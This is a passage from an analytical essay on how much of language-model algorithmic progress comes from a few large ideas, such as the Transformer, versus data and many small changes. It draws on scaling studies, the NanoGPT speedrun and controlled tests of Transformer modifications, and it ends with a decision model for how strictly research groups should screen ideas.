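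### How robust is the 72%?

The extrapolation is the most obvious weakness. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, but the estimate extends to 10^23. Over six orders of magnitude, a small error in the slope of either curve becomes a large error in the gain.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller and 25% larger. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860× when they kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they instead kept the coefficient of the fitted curve fixed. The first test is fairer, because the second also changes the loss that the curves predict within the measured range. They respond to the objection that the two scale-dependent changes make up most of the gain in every case. This is true of the two combined, but the Transformer isn't always the larger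 of them. If the other factors stay the same, a total gain of 17× leaves only about 1.8× for the Transformer, less than for Chinchilla rebalancing.

The LSTM could also be a weak baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They started from one of the best recipes from before the Transformer and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. A two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version, and removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They concede that better settings might still narrow the gap with the Transformer or change its slope, and they point out that better settings nearly closed the gap between SGD and Adam. They left out LSTM variants from after 2018, so their comparison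 doesn't show how far recurrent networks could have come with ten more years of work.

The shares also depend on the starting point. Against an early Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, the total gain is only about 9.6×, and rebalancing makes up 58% of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post by Byrnes, illustrates why the older LSTM baseline can mislead. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If the field had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips, a study with an LSTM baseline would still record an extra 10× of algorithmic progress by 2025, even though nobody had improved an algorithm in those years.

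Gundlach and colleagues accept this point and make it one of their main conclusions. They suggest that growth in compute, more than the passage of time or a stream of discoveries, may drive most of the measured progress. The Transformer's 72% is therefore its share at 2023 compute budgets, and its gain would have been smaller if budgets had stayed at their 2017 level.

Byrnes also sees Chinchilla differently, as the correction of a mistake. He argues that developers normally keep settings of this kind close to the best values, and treats Kaplan's rule as the one large exception. If he is right, the 3.7× measures the loss from that mistake and would disappear against a baseline that had never followed the rule.

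The 12% for everything else may be too low. The 2.6× is roughly the joint gain of 1.33× from the ablated components multiplied by a gain of 2× from mixture-of-experts models. The 2× figure comes from other papers and accounts for nearly three quarters of the log gain in this category. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found much larger gains from mixture-of-experts designs, one of 7× at 10^22 operations and the other of 20× at 10^20. Both found that the gain grows with compute, but they disagree about its size. Gundlach and colleagues respond that better ways of scaling these models fall outside the period they studied.

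Byrnes reached a similar conclusion by a rougher method. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2× for ideas they left out. Together these come to perhaps 10× since 2018, on top of the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience of training language models. Much of his estimate also relies on the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, so it isn't independent support for their findings.

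The largest disagreement is with Ho and colleagues, who estimated the Transformer's gain at 7.2× (95% confidence interval 3.3× to 45.7×), or about 20% of their total log gain. (Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60× to them, but Ho and colleagues seem to be quoting that figure from an older comparison on a translation benchmark.) Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and colleagues assume that the Transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. They attribute the remaining progress to a steady trend over time. If the Transformer's advantage actually grows with compute, which increases every year, their trend will include some of the Transformer's gain.

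| Assumption | LSTM to Transformer | Chinchilla rebalancing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figures of Gundlach and colleagues | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| Slope difference 25% smaller, loss fixed at 10^16 operations | 63% | 21% | 15% |
| Slope difference 25% larger, loss fixed at 10^16 operations | 78% | 12% | 9% |
| 10× for everything else, as Byrnes suggests | 62% | 14% | 24% |
| Estimate of Ho and colleagues | 20% | included in the next column | 80% |

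The first four rows use the same experiments, and the Transformer's share is above 60% in all of them, even though the totals differ by a factor of more than 70. The last row uses a different method, and the share is much lower. Experiments are better suited than a statistical fit to measuring a specific change, as Ho and colleagues say themselves, which is a reason to prefer the higher share. But the experiments are very small, and checking them at full size would be hard because it would mean training an LSTM on the budget of a frontier model.

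### Data or algorithms?

Both teams studied how well a model predicts text. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web pages, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. They explain that loss is hard to compare between models trained on different data. They also say that most common web datasets are within 3× of each other in compute efficiency, although the developers of one newer dataset claim 10×.

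Some researchers think that most of the progress compute doesn't explain comes from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) objects to calling all of it "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI considers his the best argument for this position. By its account, he points to the shift from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic data, and to how much effort companies put into getting it. One data supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. This spending shows that developers expect data to improve their models, but it doesn't measure the improvement. Millidge describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of larger models and more data, but thinks new architectures and the Muon optimizer have since begun to contribute more.

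Patel and Han trained models on combinations of seven published model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because comparing them by loss would have required a common dataset. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data brought a gain of 12.0×, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe brought 3.7×. On a log scale, data contributed about two thirds of the combined gain and recipes about one third.

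The combined gain was again smaller than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years, while the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× multiply to 44×. They still describe data and model improvements as mostly independent, because the sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both findings can be true, since a score doesn't have to rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

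This result is consistent with the Transformer accounting for a large share of progress. The oldest recipe in the experiment, GPT-2's, already used a Transformer, so the largest step came before the period began. Both studies found a small gain from changes to models since then. Gundlach and colleagues found between 1.33× and 2.7× for their four components, and Patel and Han found 3.7× for complete recipes.

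The 12.0× gain from data may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits from careful filtering because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Strict filtering can hurt a large model because it leaves less text, so the model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering helps at low compute and hurts at high compute. But Patel and Han's experiment left out synthetic data and new material from human experts, and including them could make the gain from data larger.

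Patel and Han compared whole datasets, each the product of many decisions about which pages to collect, how to extract the text and what to discard. It is therefore also unclear whether the 12.0× gain from data is the sum of many small improvements or comes mostly from a single filtering method.

Epoch AI thinks both better data and scale-dependent changes matter, and doubts that either explains all of the progress. In its newsletter, its best guess is that progress is about 10× a year across all training, including the stages after pretraining (the main training run on large amounts of text), with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. The first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues implied only 2.23× a year. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities recently improved in a year when training compute grew little, which better data explains more readily than scale does.

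Byrnes used nanochat, a modern copy of GPT-2, to check whether his account is plausible. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He splits this 600-fold saving into roughly 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from more efficient use of the chips and 8× from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total rather than measuring them, but seven months later Patel and Han's experiment gave a similar balance between data and models.

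People inside the companies may have better evidence, most of it unpublished. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to save compute, often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally very large ones of about 10×. In log gains, one 10× idea equals about 13 ideas of 1.2×, so the largest ideas' share of the total depends on how rare they are, which Amodei doesn't specify in the passage. He put the overall rate at about 4× a year. Byrnes finds this hard to believe and suspects that his estimate includes some gains twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency that a company lost by connecting more chips.

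All these estimates leave out most of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Gundlach and colleagues respond that reasoning models came after the period they studied. They cite an estimate that the shift to such models was equivalent to about a 10× increase in pretraining compute, though the models need much more computation each time someone uses them. A gain of that size would exceed the gain from Chinchilla rebalancing. Forethought says that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method developers use to train reasoning models, has probably brought the largest single leap in performance of the last few years. If so, the totals omit another of the largest ideas. Nobody has yet measured its gain at different scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer.

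### Dividing credit between ideas that need each other

In image recognition, estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the accuracy target. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model and found a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and less than one month for 88%. Old networks can reach an easy target with enough compute, but a hard target may be beyond them no matter how much compute they get, which makes newer algorithms look far better.

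Erdil and Besiroglu then asked how much of the improvement in accuracy came from algorithms, compute and data. The answer depends on the order in which one replaces the old values with the new, so they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. For the step from AlexNet to ResNet-50, this method attributed 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute. Across their other comparisons, the share attributed to algorithms ranged from 25% to 71%, and it was generally lower for later models. These figures treat all algorithms as one factor, so they don't show whether a few ideas accounted for most of the algorithmic improvement.

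The same rule could divide credit between individual ideas. Suppose idea A alone gives a gain of 1.2×, idea B alone gives 1.5×, and the two together give 6×.

| Method | Log gain credited to A | Log gain credited to B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add A first, then B | 0.18 | 1.61 | 1.79 |
| Add B first, then A | 1.39 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| Shapley value (average of both orders) | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.79 |
| Remove each one from the finished model | 1.39 | 1.61 | 3.00 |

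A history that credits each idea with the improvement seen when it arrived will favour the last piece of a successful combination, because adding that piece also makes the earlier ones more valuable. Ablations of a finished model instead credit every idea with the full benefit of the combination, so the separate gains in this example multiply to 20× when the true gain is 6×. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues showed the same pattern.

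Adam's value depended on the architecture it was used with. Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the leading LSTMs used plain SGD or another optimizer instead, so a researcher who judged Adam on those networks would have seen little reason to value it. Much of its value came later, with the Transformer. The Shapley value splits the credit between the two, but the split is a convention, and we can't use it to work out how the field would have developed without either idea. An exact calculation also takes a lot of compute, since ten ideas require a result for every combination, which means 1,024 trained models. Erdil and Besiroglu avoided this because they had only three factors and a fitted formula to supply the results.

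Some progress also comes from long series of small steps. In 2022 Karpathy updated a neural network from 1989 with a modern loss function, optimizer and other training methods. Ho and colleagues report that this cut its error rate by 60% without making the network larger.

ConvNeXt is a larger example. By 2021 Transformers had overtaken convolutional networks, an older type that scans an image with small filters, and many researchers credited attention. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed a standard ResNet-50 step by step, borrowing design choices from Transformers but not attention. A modern training recipe raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The team then changed how the network divides computation between its stages, used larger filters, removed some of the activation and normalization layers, and made several other adjustments. None of these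 later changes added more than about one percentage point. The final network reached 82.0%, compared with 81.3% for Swin-T, a Transformer of similar size.

ConvNeXt closed the gap of about five accuracy points between the original ResNet-50 and Swin-T with about a dozen changes, most of which other researchers had already published. Someone who compared only those two models would have attributed the gap to one large idea. The largest change, the training recipe, produced almost half of the improvement and itself combined several changes, including AdamW, stronger distortion of the training images and more than three times as many passes through the data. Because of the longer training, the accuracy figures don't convert directly into a compute-equivalent gain.

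The order of the steps matters as well. Liu and colleagues applied them in one sequence, using the Transformer as a guide to what might work, so a step that added 0.1 points might have added more at another stage. Their starting network already had residual connections and normalization, and the small steps might have been worth much less without them.

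## Is the value of all ideas tried heavy-tailed, or only skewed?

The Transformer's 72% share and the steps that led to ConvNeXt describe ideas that researchers kept. A group deciding what to test next has a larger set of ideas to consider, most of which will fail. Their values may only be skewed, with many failures, some small gains, and larger gains that quickly become rarer as their size increases. If the values are heavy-tailed instead, the group should expect an occasional gain far larger than any it has seen.

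Published lists rarely include every idea above some value, and if more valuable ideas are more likely to be listed, the tail can look heavier than it is. Suppose the true tail index is 3 and an idea's chance of being listed is proportional to its value. This selection multiplies the density by the value, which lowers the tail index by one, so the listed ideas have a tail index of 2. The top 1% of listed ideas then hold 10% of the list's total value, compared with 5% for the top 1% of all ideas.

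The number of failures matters too. A hundred successes from 200 attempts may have the same tail index as a hundred from 10,000, but in the second case a group has to test 50 times as many ideas to find each success.

### Controlled tests of published changes

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) built 51 variants of a 223-million-parameter Transformer for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They trained each variant with the same settings and, where possible, kept either its size or its computation close to the baseline's. Only 15 reached a lower final loss than the baseline's 1.838. The best was the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, at 1.758. The worst, at 2.385, reused one set of weights in every layer and also shrank and shared the token embeddings.

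Even 15 overstates the number of useful ideas. Five of the 15 are versions of one idea, the gated linear unit, which multiplies two transformations of the same input. Another, the mixture of softmaxes, lowered the loss by 0.017 but needed 47% more computation. Untying the embeddings lowered the loss by 0.004, less than the typical variation between shorter runs of the baseline.

We can roughly convert these losses into compute using the baseline's progress during training. Its loss fell from 2.182 to 1.838 while the number of training steps grew eightfold. At that average rate, the Switch Transformer's improvement is equivalent to using about 1.6× as much compute, and the improvement from SwiGLU, the best gated linear unit, to about 1.3×. Loss falls more slowly late in training, so both figures are probably somewhat low.

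Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Across three baseline runs with different random seeds, the score had a standard deviation of 0.0021. If all 19 changes did nothing, noise of this size would still put the best of them about 0.004 above the baseline on average.

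| Study | Changes tested | Nominally better than the baseline | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 51 | 15 | loss lower by 0.080 | loss higher by 0.547 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 | 12 | accuracy higher by 0.009 | accuracy lower by 0.161 |

Only two of the 12 nominal improvements remained significant after Zhao and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. One, HybridNorm, then failed to train at three billion parameters with any of three seeds. The other, Softpick, sets attention weights to zero when they are below the average. Its gain of 0.009 is a little more than half of what the baseline gained from growing to three billion parameters with about 2.5 times the compute. Very roughly, Softpick is therefore equivalent to using 1.7 times the compute.

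The values in both studies are skewed towards harm. Most changes did little, the best brought modest gains, and a few, in the long lower tail, did serious damage. A group doesn't have to adopt a harmful change, so it loses only the effort of testing it.

Neither study sampled from all the ideas that someone might try. Most of the changes came from papers that reported a benefit, which should make them better than a typical untested idea. But both teams kept the settings that suited the baseline, which may have put the changes at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues checked how much this mattered for one variant, the Universal Transformer. They tried 25 configurations and lowered its loss at an early point in training from 2.40 to 2.265, but the baseline had reached 2.182 by then.

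A change's measured value also depends on how it is tested. Zhao and colleagues found that Attention Residuals lowered accuracy by 0.061, but Qin and colleagues estimated the method's compute-equivalent gain at 1.35×. Zhao and colleagues tested one variant of the method under a fixed recipe, and they acknowledge that some changes that failed in their experiments may help at larger scales.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

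The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires entrants to use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. Entrants must also show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss across runs meets the target. The starting point was a 124-million-parameter model that took 45 minutes to train. By October 2025, the 41st record stood at 2.345 minutes, according to a later copy of *Modded-NanoGPT*.

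The log gain of a record is the logarithm of the ratio of the previous time to the new one. The organisers changed the timing rules after record 21 and timed that record again, which splits the list into two halves of 20 steps each.

| Records | Mean log gain | Largest gain | Share of total log gain from the largest 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 21 | 0.137 | 1.47× | 27% |
| 22 to 41 | 0.013 | 1.04× | 26% |
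| All 40 steps | 0.075 | 1.47× | 46% |

If the steps followed an exponential distribution, whose tail is not heavy, the largest 10% would make up about 31% or 32% of the total in samples of this size. All 40 steps together look much more concentrated than that, but each half is slightly less concentrated. The apparent heavy tail comes from mixing early steps, made when improvements were easy to find, with later steps that were about a tenth as large. Any list that covers a long period can look heavy-tailed for the same reason.

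The gains have stayed small since then. *TrainBridge* (2026) puts the 50th record at 128 seconds, an average gain of about 1% per record after the 41st. *Aster* (2026) reports that three records set by AI systems improved the time by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%.

However, a record doesn't always correspond to a single idea. The largest step, record 5, combined four changes, including a new activation function and normalization of the queries and keys. The second largest came from a better learning rate and rotary embeddings, so part of the gain came from fixing a badly tuned baseline. The third largest came from switching to FlexAttention, a software tool for computing attention efficiently. The contest also measures time, so a new version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training, counts as progress even though it doesn't change the model.

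METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records up to March 2026 with the help of an AI coding agent. By then the total speedup was 31×. METR attributes a speedup of about 21×, or about 89% of the total log gain, to contributions it calls shallow or moderate, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known technique. METR's example of a breakthrough is the Muon optimizer, whose first record was a speedup of only 1.26×. Developers of much larger models later adopted Muon, so its value in this contest may be a poor guide to its value to them.

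METR also warns that the record list leaves out failed attempts. The number of failures behind each record may have varied a lot. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 before it fell quickly again. We can't tell from the list alone whether people tried less in those months or failed more.

### Searches that record their failures

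One team of contestants did describe its failures. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports on a couple of dozen branches, each with a different change to the record-holding code, such as Dynamic Tanh or manifold-constrained hyper-connections. About a third of the ideas failed in a single test run, and most of the branches made the result worse. One set a record, cutting the time from about 81.8 to 81.2 seconds.

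The successful change removes the part of each token's attention output that points in the same direction as the token's own value vector, because the model already has that information. When the team removed all of it in three layers, the model narrowly missed the target loss. The team then let the model learn how much to remove in each attention head and applied the change to more layers. This lowered the loss enough to save 30 of 1,440 training steps.

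djdumpling explains the many failures by the maturity of the code. Contributors had tuned the existing components for months, so a replacement had to beat a well-tuned rival, whereas an addition only had to be better than nothing. If this is right, the distribution of values depends on how long people have already worked on a recipe. A mature recipe may offer almost nothing but small gains, while the same ideas might have been worth much more two years earlier.

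Automated search could provide data on many more failures, since the software can log every attempt. Andrej Karpathy has run such a search on nanochat with a system called autoresearch. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a larger search in which two AI coding agents made about 10,000 runs over two weeks. They worked on a speedrun track that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a gain of 1.02×. In one phase they could test only ideas that passed a check for novelty, and none of these improved on the baseline.

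The 10,000 runs tested fewer than 10,000 distinct ideas, because many of them tried different values of the same settings, repeated a result with another random seed, or removed components to see which ones helped. The final recipe also combines many methods, several of which human contestants had published during the search. To estimate a tail index from such a search, a researcher would need to group the runs into distinct ideas and measure the gain from each. Prime Intellect has released the logs, so someone could attempt this, but its own account doesn't list the distinct ideas and their gains.

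### How the unit changes the tail

The speedrun's improvement is more concentrated in a few records when measured in minutes than in log gain. The four records that saved the most minutes account for 70% of all minutes saved, while the four with the largest log gains account for 46% of the total log gain. Early records saved more minutes because the runs were longer then.

Gains that follow a Pareto distribution have exponential logarithms, and the reverse also holds. If log gains follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, the mean log gain is 1/λ and

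P(gain above x) = P(log gain above ln x) = e^(−λ·ln x) = x^(−λ).

The tail index of the gains is therefore α = λ, so the mean log gain determines how heavy their tail is.

| | Mean log gain 0.2 | Mean log gain 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index of the gains | 5 | 1.43 |
| Ideas with a gain above 2× | 3% | 37% |
| Ideas with a gain above 10× | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 27 |
| Share of the top 1% in the sum of log gains | 6% | 6% |
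| Share of the top 1% in the sum of gains | 2.5% | 25% |

An idea with a gain of 1× is worthless, so a group may prefer to count only the part of each gain above 1×. The top 1% of ideas then account for 9% of the total in the first case and 35% in the second. The variance of the gains becomes infinite when the mean log gain reaches 0.5, and the mean does when it reaches 1. The first 20 steps of the speedrun have a mean log gain of 0.137, which corresponds to a tail index of about 7. With that tail index, only one step in 160 would exceed 2×.

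Accuracy can't have a heavy upper tail at all, because it has a maximum. The baseline of Zhao and colleagues scored 0.483, so no change could have added more than 0.517. Loss has a similar limit, because a model can't predict text perfectly. Researchers often describe the loss at compute C as

L = E + A·C^(−b),

where E is the part that no amount of compute removes. An idea that cuts the remaining part by a fraction r has a compute-equivalent gain of (1 − r)^(−1/b). If b is 0.1, a cut of 10% is worth 2.9×, a cut of 20% is worth 9.3× and a cut of 30% is worth 35×. A study that reports only losses or accuracies can therefore make a very valuable idea look like the top of a narrow range.

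Dario Amodei describes many gains at AI companies near 1.2×, some near 2× and a few near 10×, which suggests a heavier tail than the public data do. If such gains follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, then 100 ideas above 1.2× would include 36 above 2× and one or two above 10×. With α = 5, a company would need about 40,000 ideas above 1.2× to expect one above 10×. His description fits α = 2 much better.

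His estimate of total progress limits how common the largest gains can be. At 4× a year, a single 10× idea equals 20 months of progress, so companies can't be adopting such ideas more than once every 20 months on average. If one arrives every five years, these ideas account for a third of the total log gain.

Amodei's account has no published data behind it, and he runs a company that benefits from a reputation for finding such ideas. In the passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, he also defines these ideas broadly, including ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware as well as changes to the model.

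### Testing for a power law

Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman published the standard method for testing whether data follow a power law in 2009. It starts by estimating the tail index from the n values above x_min:

α = n / (sum of ln(x / x_min)).

This is one divided by the average log of x/x_min, so fitting a Pareto distribution to gains is the same as fitting an exponential to log gains. The method chooses the x_min for which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. It then generates many artificial samples from the fitted power law and counts how many fit worse than the real data. If fewer than about one in ten do, the researcher rejects the power law.

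A power law that passes this check may still be the wrong model, because a lognormal might fit just as well. The last step therefore compares the likelihood of the data under the two distributions and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

With a few dozen observations, even the first step gives only an imprecise estimate of α, because the standard error is roughly α/√n. If 40 ideas give an estimate of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.0. The mean is barely finite at the low end of that interval, and the variance is close to finite at the high end. Only ideas above x_min count, so a group might need to try hundreds of ideas to get 40 above it.

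Separating a power law from a lognormal takes even more data. If log gains follow the upper half of a bell curve, a researcher would need about 120 gains before the likelihood comparison typically reached two standard errors. This is one of the easier cases, because the curve bends clearly away from the exponential that log gains would follow under a power law. Further out in the tail, the two distributions look more alike, so the researcher would need more gains. Narang and colleagues found 15 improvements, and the speedrun's 40 steps don't come from a single distribution. Economists had far more observations when they estimated the tail for changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine.

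The controlled tests still rule out one version of the heavy-tail claim for published changes to small Transformers. If all 70 gains came from a Pareto distribution that starts at 1× with an index of 1.43, about 26 of them should have exceeded 2×. By the rough conversions above, none seems to have done so.

But the tests can't exclude a mixture in which nearly all ideas are worth little and a few come from a heavy tail. Even if none of 70 changes has a gain above 10×, the true frequency of such changes could still be as high as one in 24, at 95% confidence. The public data show a skew and no sign of a heavy tail, but the samples are too small to contain many of the rare successes that would show whether the tail is heavy.

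### Citations as a measure of value

Citations offer much larger samples. Newman estimated a tail index of about 2.0 for citations to scientific papers, which implies that the top 1% of papers receive roughly 10% of all citations. *Nature*'s 2025 analysis of this century's most-cited papers ranked the residual-network paper by He and colleagues first, so at least one famous deep learning idea is also at the extreme end of this distribution.

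Citations can become concentrated even if all papers are equally valuable. Researchers tend to find and cite papers that others have already cited, a process known as cumulative advantage. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned this into a mathematical model. Each new paper cites m earlier ones on average, and the probability that it cites a given paper is proportional to that paper's existing citations plus a constant k. The resulting distribution has a tail index of 1 + k/m. If k equals m, the index is 2, which matches Newman's estimate, even though every paper in the model is equally good. Citation counts in the model differ because early papers have longer to collect citations and because small early leads grow.

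Real papers differ in value, and a useful method is more likely to get its first citations. But the tail index of citations can't separate the effect of a paper's value from cumulative advantage.

Citations also measure how many people use an idea more than how much each user gains. The 1.67× gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for AdamW is modest, but a very large number of projects can get it. If use is heavy-tailed across ideas, their total value to the field can be too, even when the gain per project isn't. A group that screens ideas for its own models has less reason to care about this total, because it benefits only from the gain in those models.

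## Does a heavy tail make a missed winner cost more than a tested dud?

The public data are not enough to show whether a few untested ideas are worth far more than the rest, and a group has to decide how strictly to screen before it finds out. Missing a winner loses more than testing a dud under any distribution, because a winner is by definition worth more than the resources used to test it. A heavy tail widens this difference only under some conditions.

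### When an idea is worth testing

Suppose the next test of an idea costs c and reliably shows whether the idea is a winner. Let V be the average value of a winner after the cost of adopting it, and let p be the probability that this idea is a winner, given everything the group knows so far. Testing the idea gains pV − c on average, so the test is worthwhile when

p > c/V.

If an average winner is worth 20 times the cost of a test, the group should test every idea with more than a 5% chance of being a winner. If the test finds only a share s of the winners, the threshold rises to c/(sV), where c is the cost of a test and V is the average value of a winner.

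In the same terms, testing a dud wastes c and dropping a winner loses V − c. Suppose that of 1,000 ideas, 990 are worth nothing, nine are worth 1 and one is worth 100, and that a full test uses c = 0.05. The ten winners are worth 10.9 on average, so dropping one loses 10.85 on average, as much as testing 217 duds wastes.

The group can choose between two cheap screens, whose own cost is small enough to ignore.

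| | Lenient screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of winners passed | 95% | 60% |
| Share of duds passed | 30% | 5% |
| Expected number of full tests | 306.5 | 55.5 |
| Cost of the full tests | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| Expected value found | 103.6 | 65.4 |
| **Expected net value** | **88.2** | **62.6** |
| Expected net value if all ten winners are worth 1 | −5.8 | 3.2 |

The lenient screen is better by about 26 in the original example, but worse if every winner is worth 1. It sends 251 extra ideas to a full test, and on average 3.5 of them are winners, so each has about a 1.4% chance of being one. That is above the threshold of 0.46% when V is 10.9, but below the threshold of 5% when V is 1. The two screens do equally well when an average winner is worth about 3.6, or 72 times the cost of a test.

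Even the high value of V doesn't justify testing everything. Fully testing all 1,000 ideas would net only 59, less than using either screen, because an idea that fails the lenient screen has a 0.07% chance of being a winner.

The rule also determines how much evidence a group needs from its screening test. In this example, one idea in 100 is a winner. If V is 10.9, the group should drop an idea only if its result is at least 2.2 times as likely for a dud as for a winner. If V is 1, the group should keep an idea only if its result is at least 5.2 times as likely for a winner as for a dud.

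### The average winner decides

Reducing the value of the largest idea from 100 to 1 removed the outlier, but it also cut the total value from 109 to 10. Either change could explain why these numbers seem to support leniency when value is heavy-tailed.

To separate the two effects, we can first remove the outlier by making all ten winners worth 10.9 each. The expected net values are unchanged, at 88.2 for the lenient screen and 62.6 for the strict one. If we instead keep the outlier but divide every original value by ten, nine ideas are worth 0.1 each and one is worth 10. The strict screen then nets 3.8 and the lenient one loses 5.0, although the largest idea still holds 92% of the value.

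A heavy tail therefore makes no difference by itself to a risk-neutral group, which cares only about the expected total, if its screen passes small and large winners at the same rate. Such a group needs to know the average value of a winner, how common winners are and what a test costs. The tail can still matter because it makes that average value hard to estimate, because a screen may pass large and small winners at different rates, and because a group may be able to use only its best find.

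### Learning from past results

Suppose a group has fully tested 200 of the 1,000 ideas, chosen at random. There is an 80% chance that the idea worth 100 is not among them. In that case, the group will probably have found one or two winners worth 1 each. If it takes these as typical, it will set its threshold at 5% and choose the strict screen, which will leave it about 26 worse off for every 1,000 ideas.

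If the sample does include the large idea, the group will overestimate V at about 36. This does little harm, because the lenient screen is still the better choice. Underestimating V does more harm and is also far more likely. Underestimates are also more likely with a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, where the average of even a large sample falls below the true mean about two times in three.

Comparing the screens directly can mislead the group too. Suppose it applies both to many batches of 1,000 such ideas, and every idea that passes the strict screen also passes the lenient one. In 65% of the batches, both screens find the large idea or both miss it, and the strict screen comes out ahead by about 9. In the other 35%, only the lenient screen finds it and comes out ahead by about 91. A manager who judged the screens by which one usually did better would pick the one that is worse on average.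 If each batch instead had ten winners worth 10.9 each, the lenient screen would come out ahead in almost every batch, and the group would quickly learn which to use.

### When large winners are easier to see

The example assumes that a screen is as likely to miss an idea worth 100 as an idea worth 1. This is often unrealistic, because a large effect is easier to distinguish from noise in a small test.

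Suppose both screens always pass the largest idea and keep their old pass rates for everything else. The strict screen then nets 102.6 and the lenient one 93.2. The lenient screen's only advantage is finding about three more ideas worth 1 each, which is too little to make up for 250 extra tests. In this case the heavy tail favors strict screening, because nearly all of the value is in an idea that the group would find anyway.

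The opposite happens if the screening test is biased against the large idea, for example because the idea only works at scale. If the strict screen passes that idea just 20% of the time, the expected net value falls to 22.6. A heavy tail therefore makes it more important to know how often a screen passes the largest winners, and it can favour either kind of screen.

### When only the best idea counts

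So far, the group has adopted every winner. But some ideas compete for the same place in a model. A developer needs only one optimizer for its large weight matrices, so a group that finds three good ones will probably use the best and gain little from the others.

The value of trying more ideas then depends on how fast the largest value grows, which for a Pareto distribution is roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). This rate follows from the probability that all n values are below some large x:

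(1 − (x_min/x)^α)^n ≈ e^(−n·(x_min/x)^α).

This probability depends on n and x only through n/x^α. If n doubles, x has to be 2^(1/α) times as large to give the same probability. The largest value from a normal distribution grows very slowly with n, rather than as a power of n.

| Distribution of value | Growth of the largest value with twice as many ideas | With ten times as many ideas |
|---|---|---|
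| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.59× | 4.64× |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.26× | 2.15× |
| Normal with mean zero, starting from 1,000 ideas | 1.06× | 1.19× |

The gap between the best and second-best ideas also matters, because a group that misses the best idea can use the second. This substitution loses 40% of the best idea's value on average under a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, compared with about 9% for 1,000 draws from a normal distribution. In this situation, missing the best idea loses more value under a heavy tail, even when the average value of an idea is the same.

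A group that can adopt only one idea has less reason to screen leniently than a group that can adopt them all, though a heavy tail narrows the difference. Passing 95% of winners instead of 60% raises the total value found by 58% under any distribution, but it raises the value of the best find by only about 36% under a heavy tail with α = 1.5, and by about 4% under the normal distribution.

These figures use the gain itself as the measure of value. If the group cares about log gains instead, doubling the number of ideas at α = 1.5 adds 0.46 to the expected largest log gain, an increase of only 9% when starting from 1,000 ideas.

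### Many small tests or a few large ones

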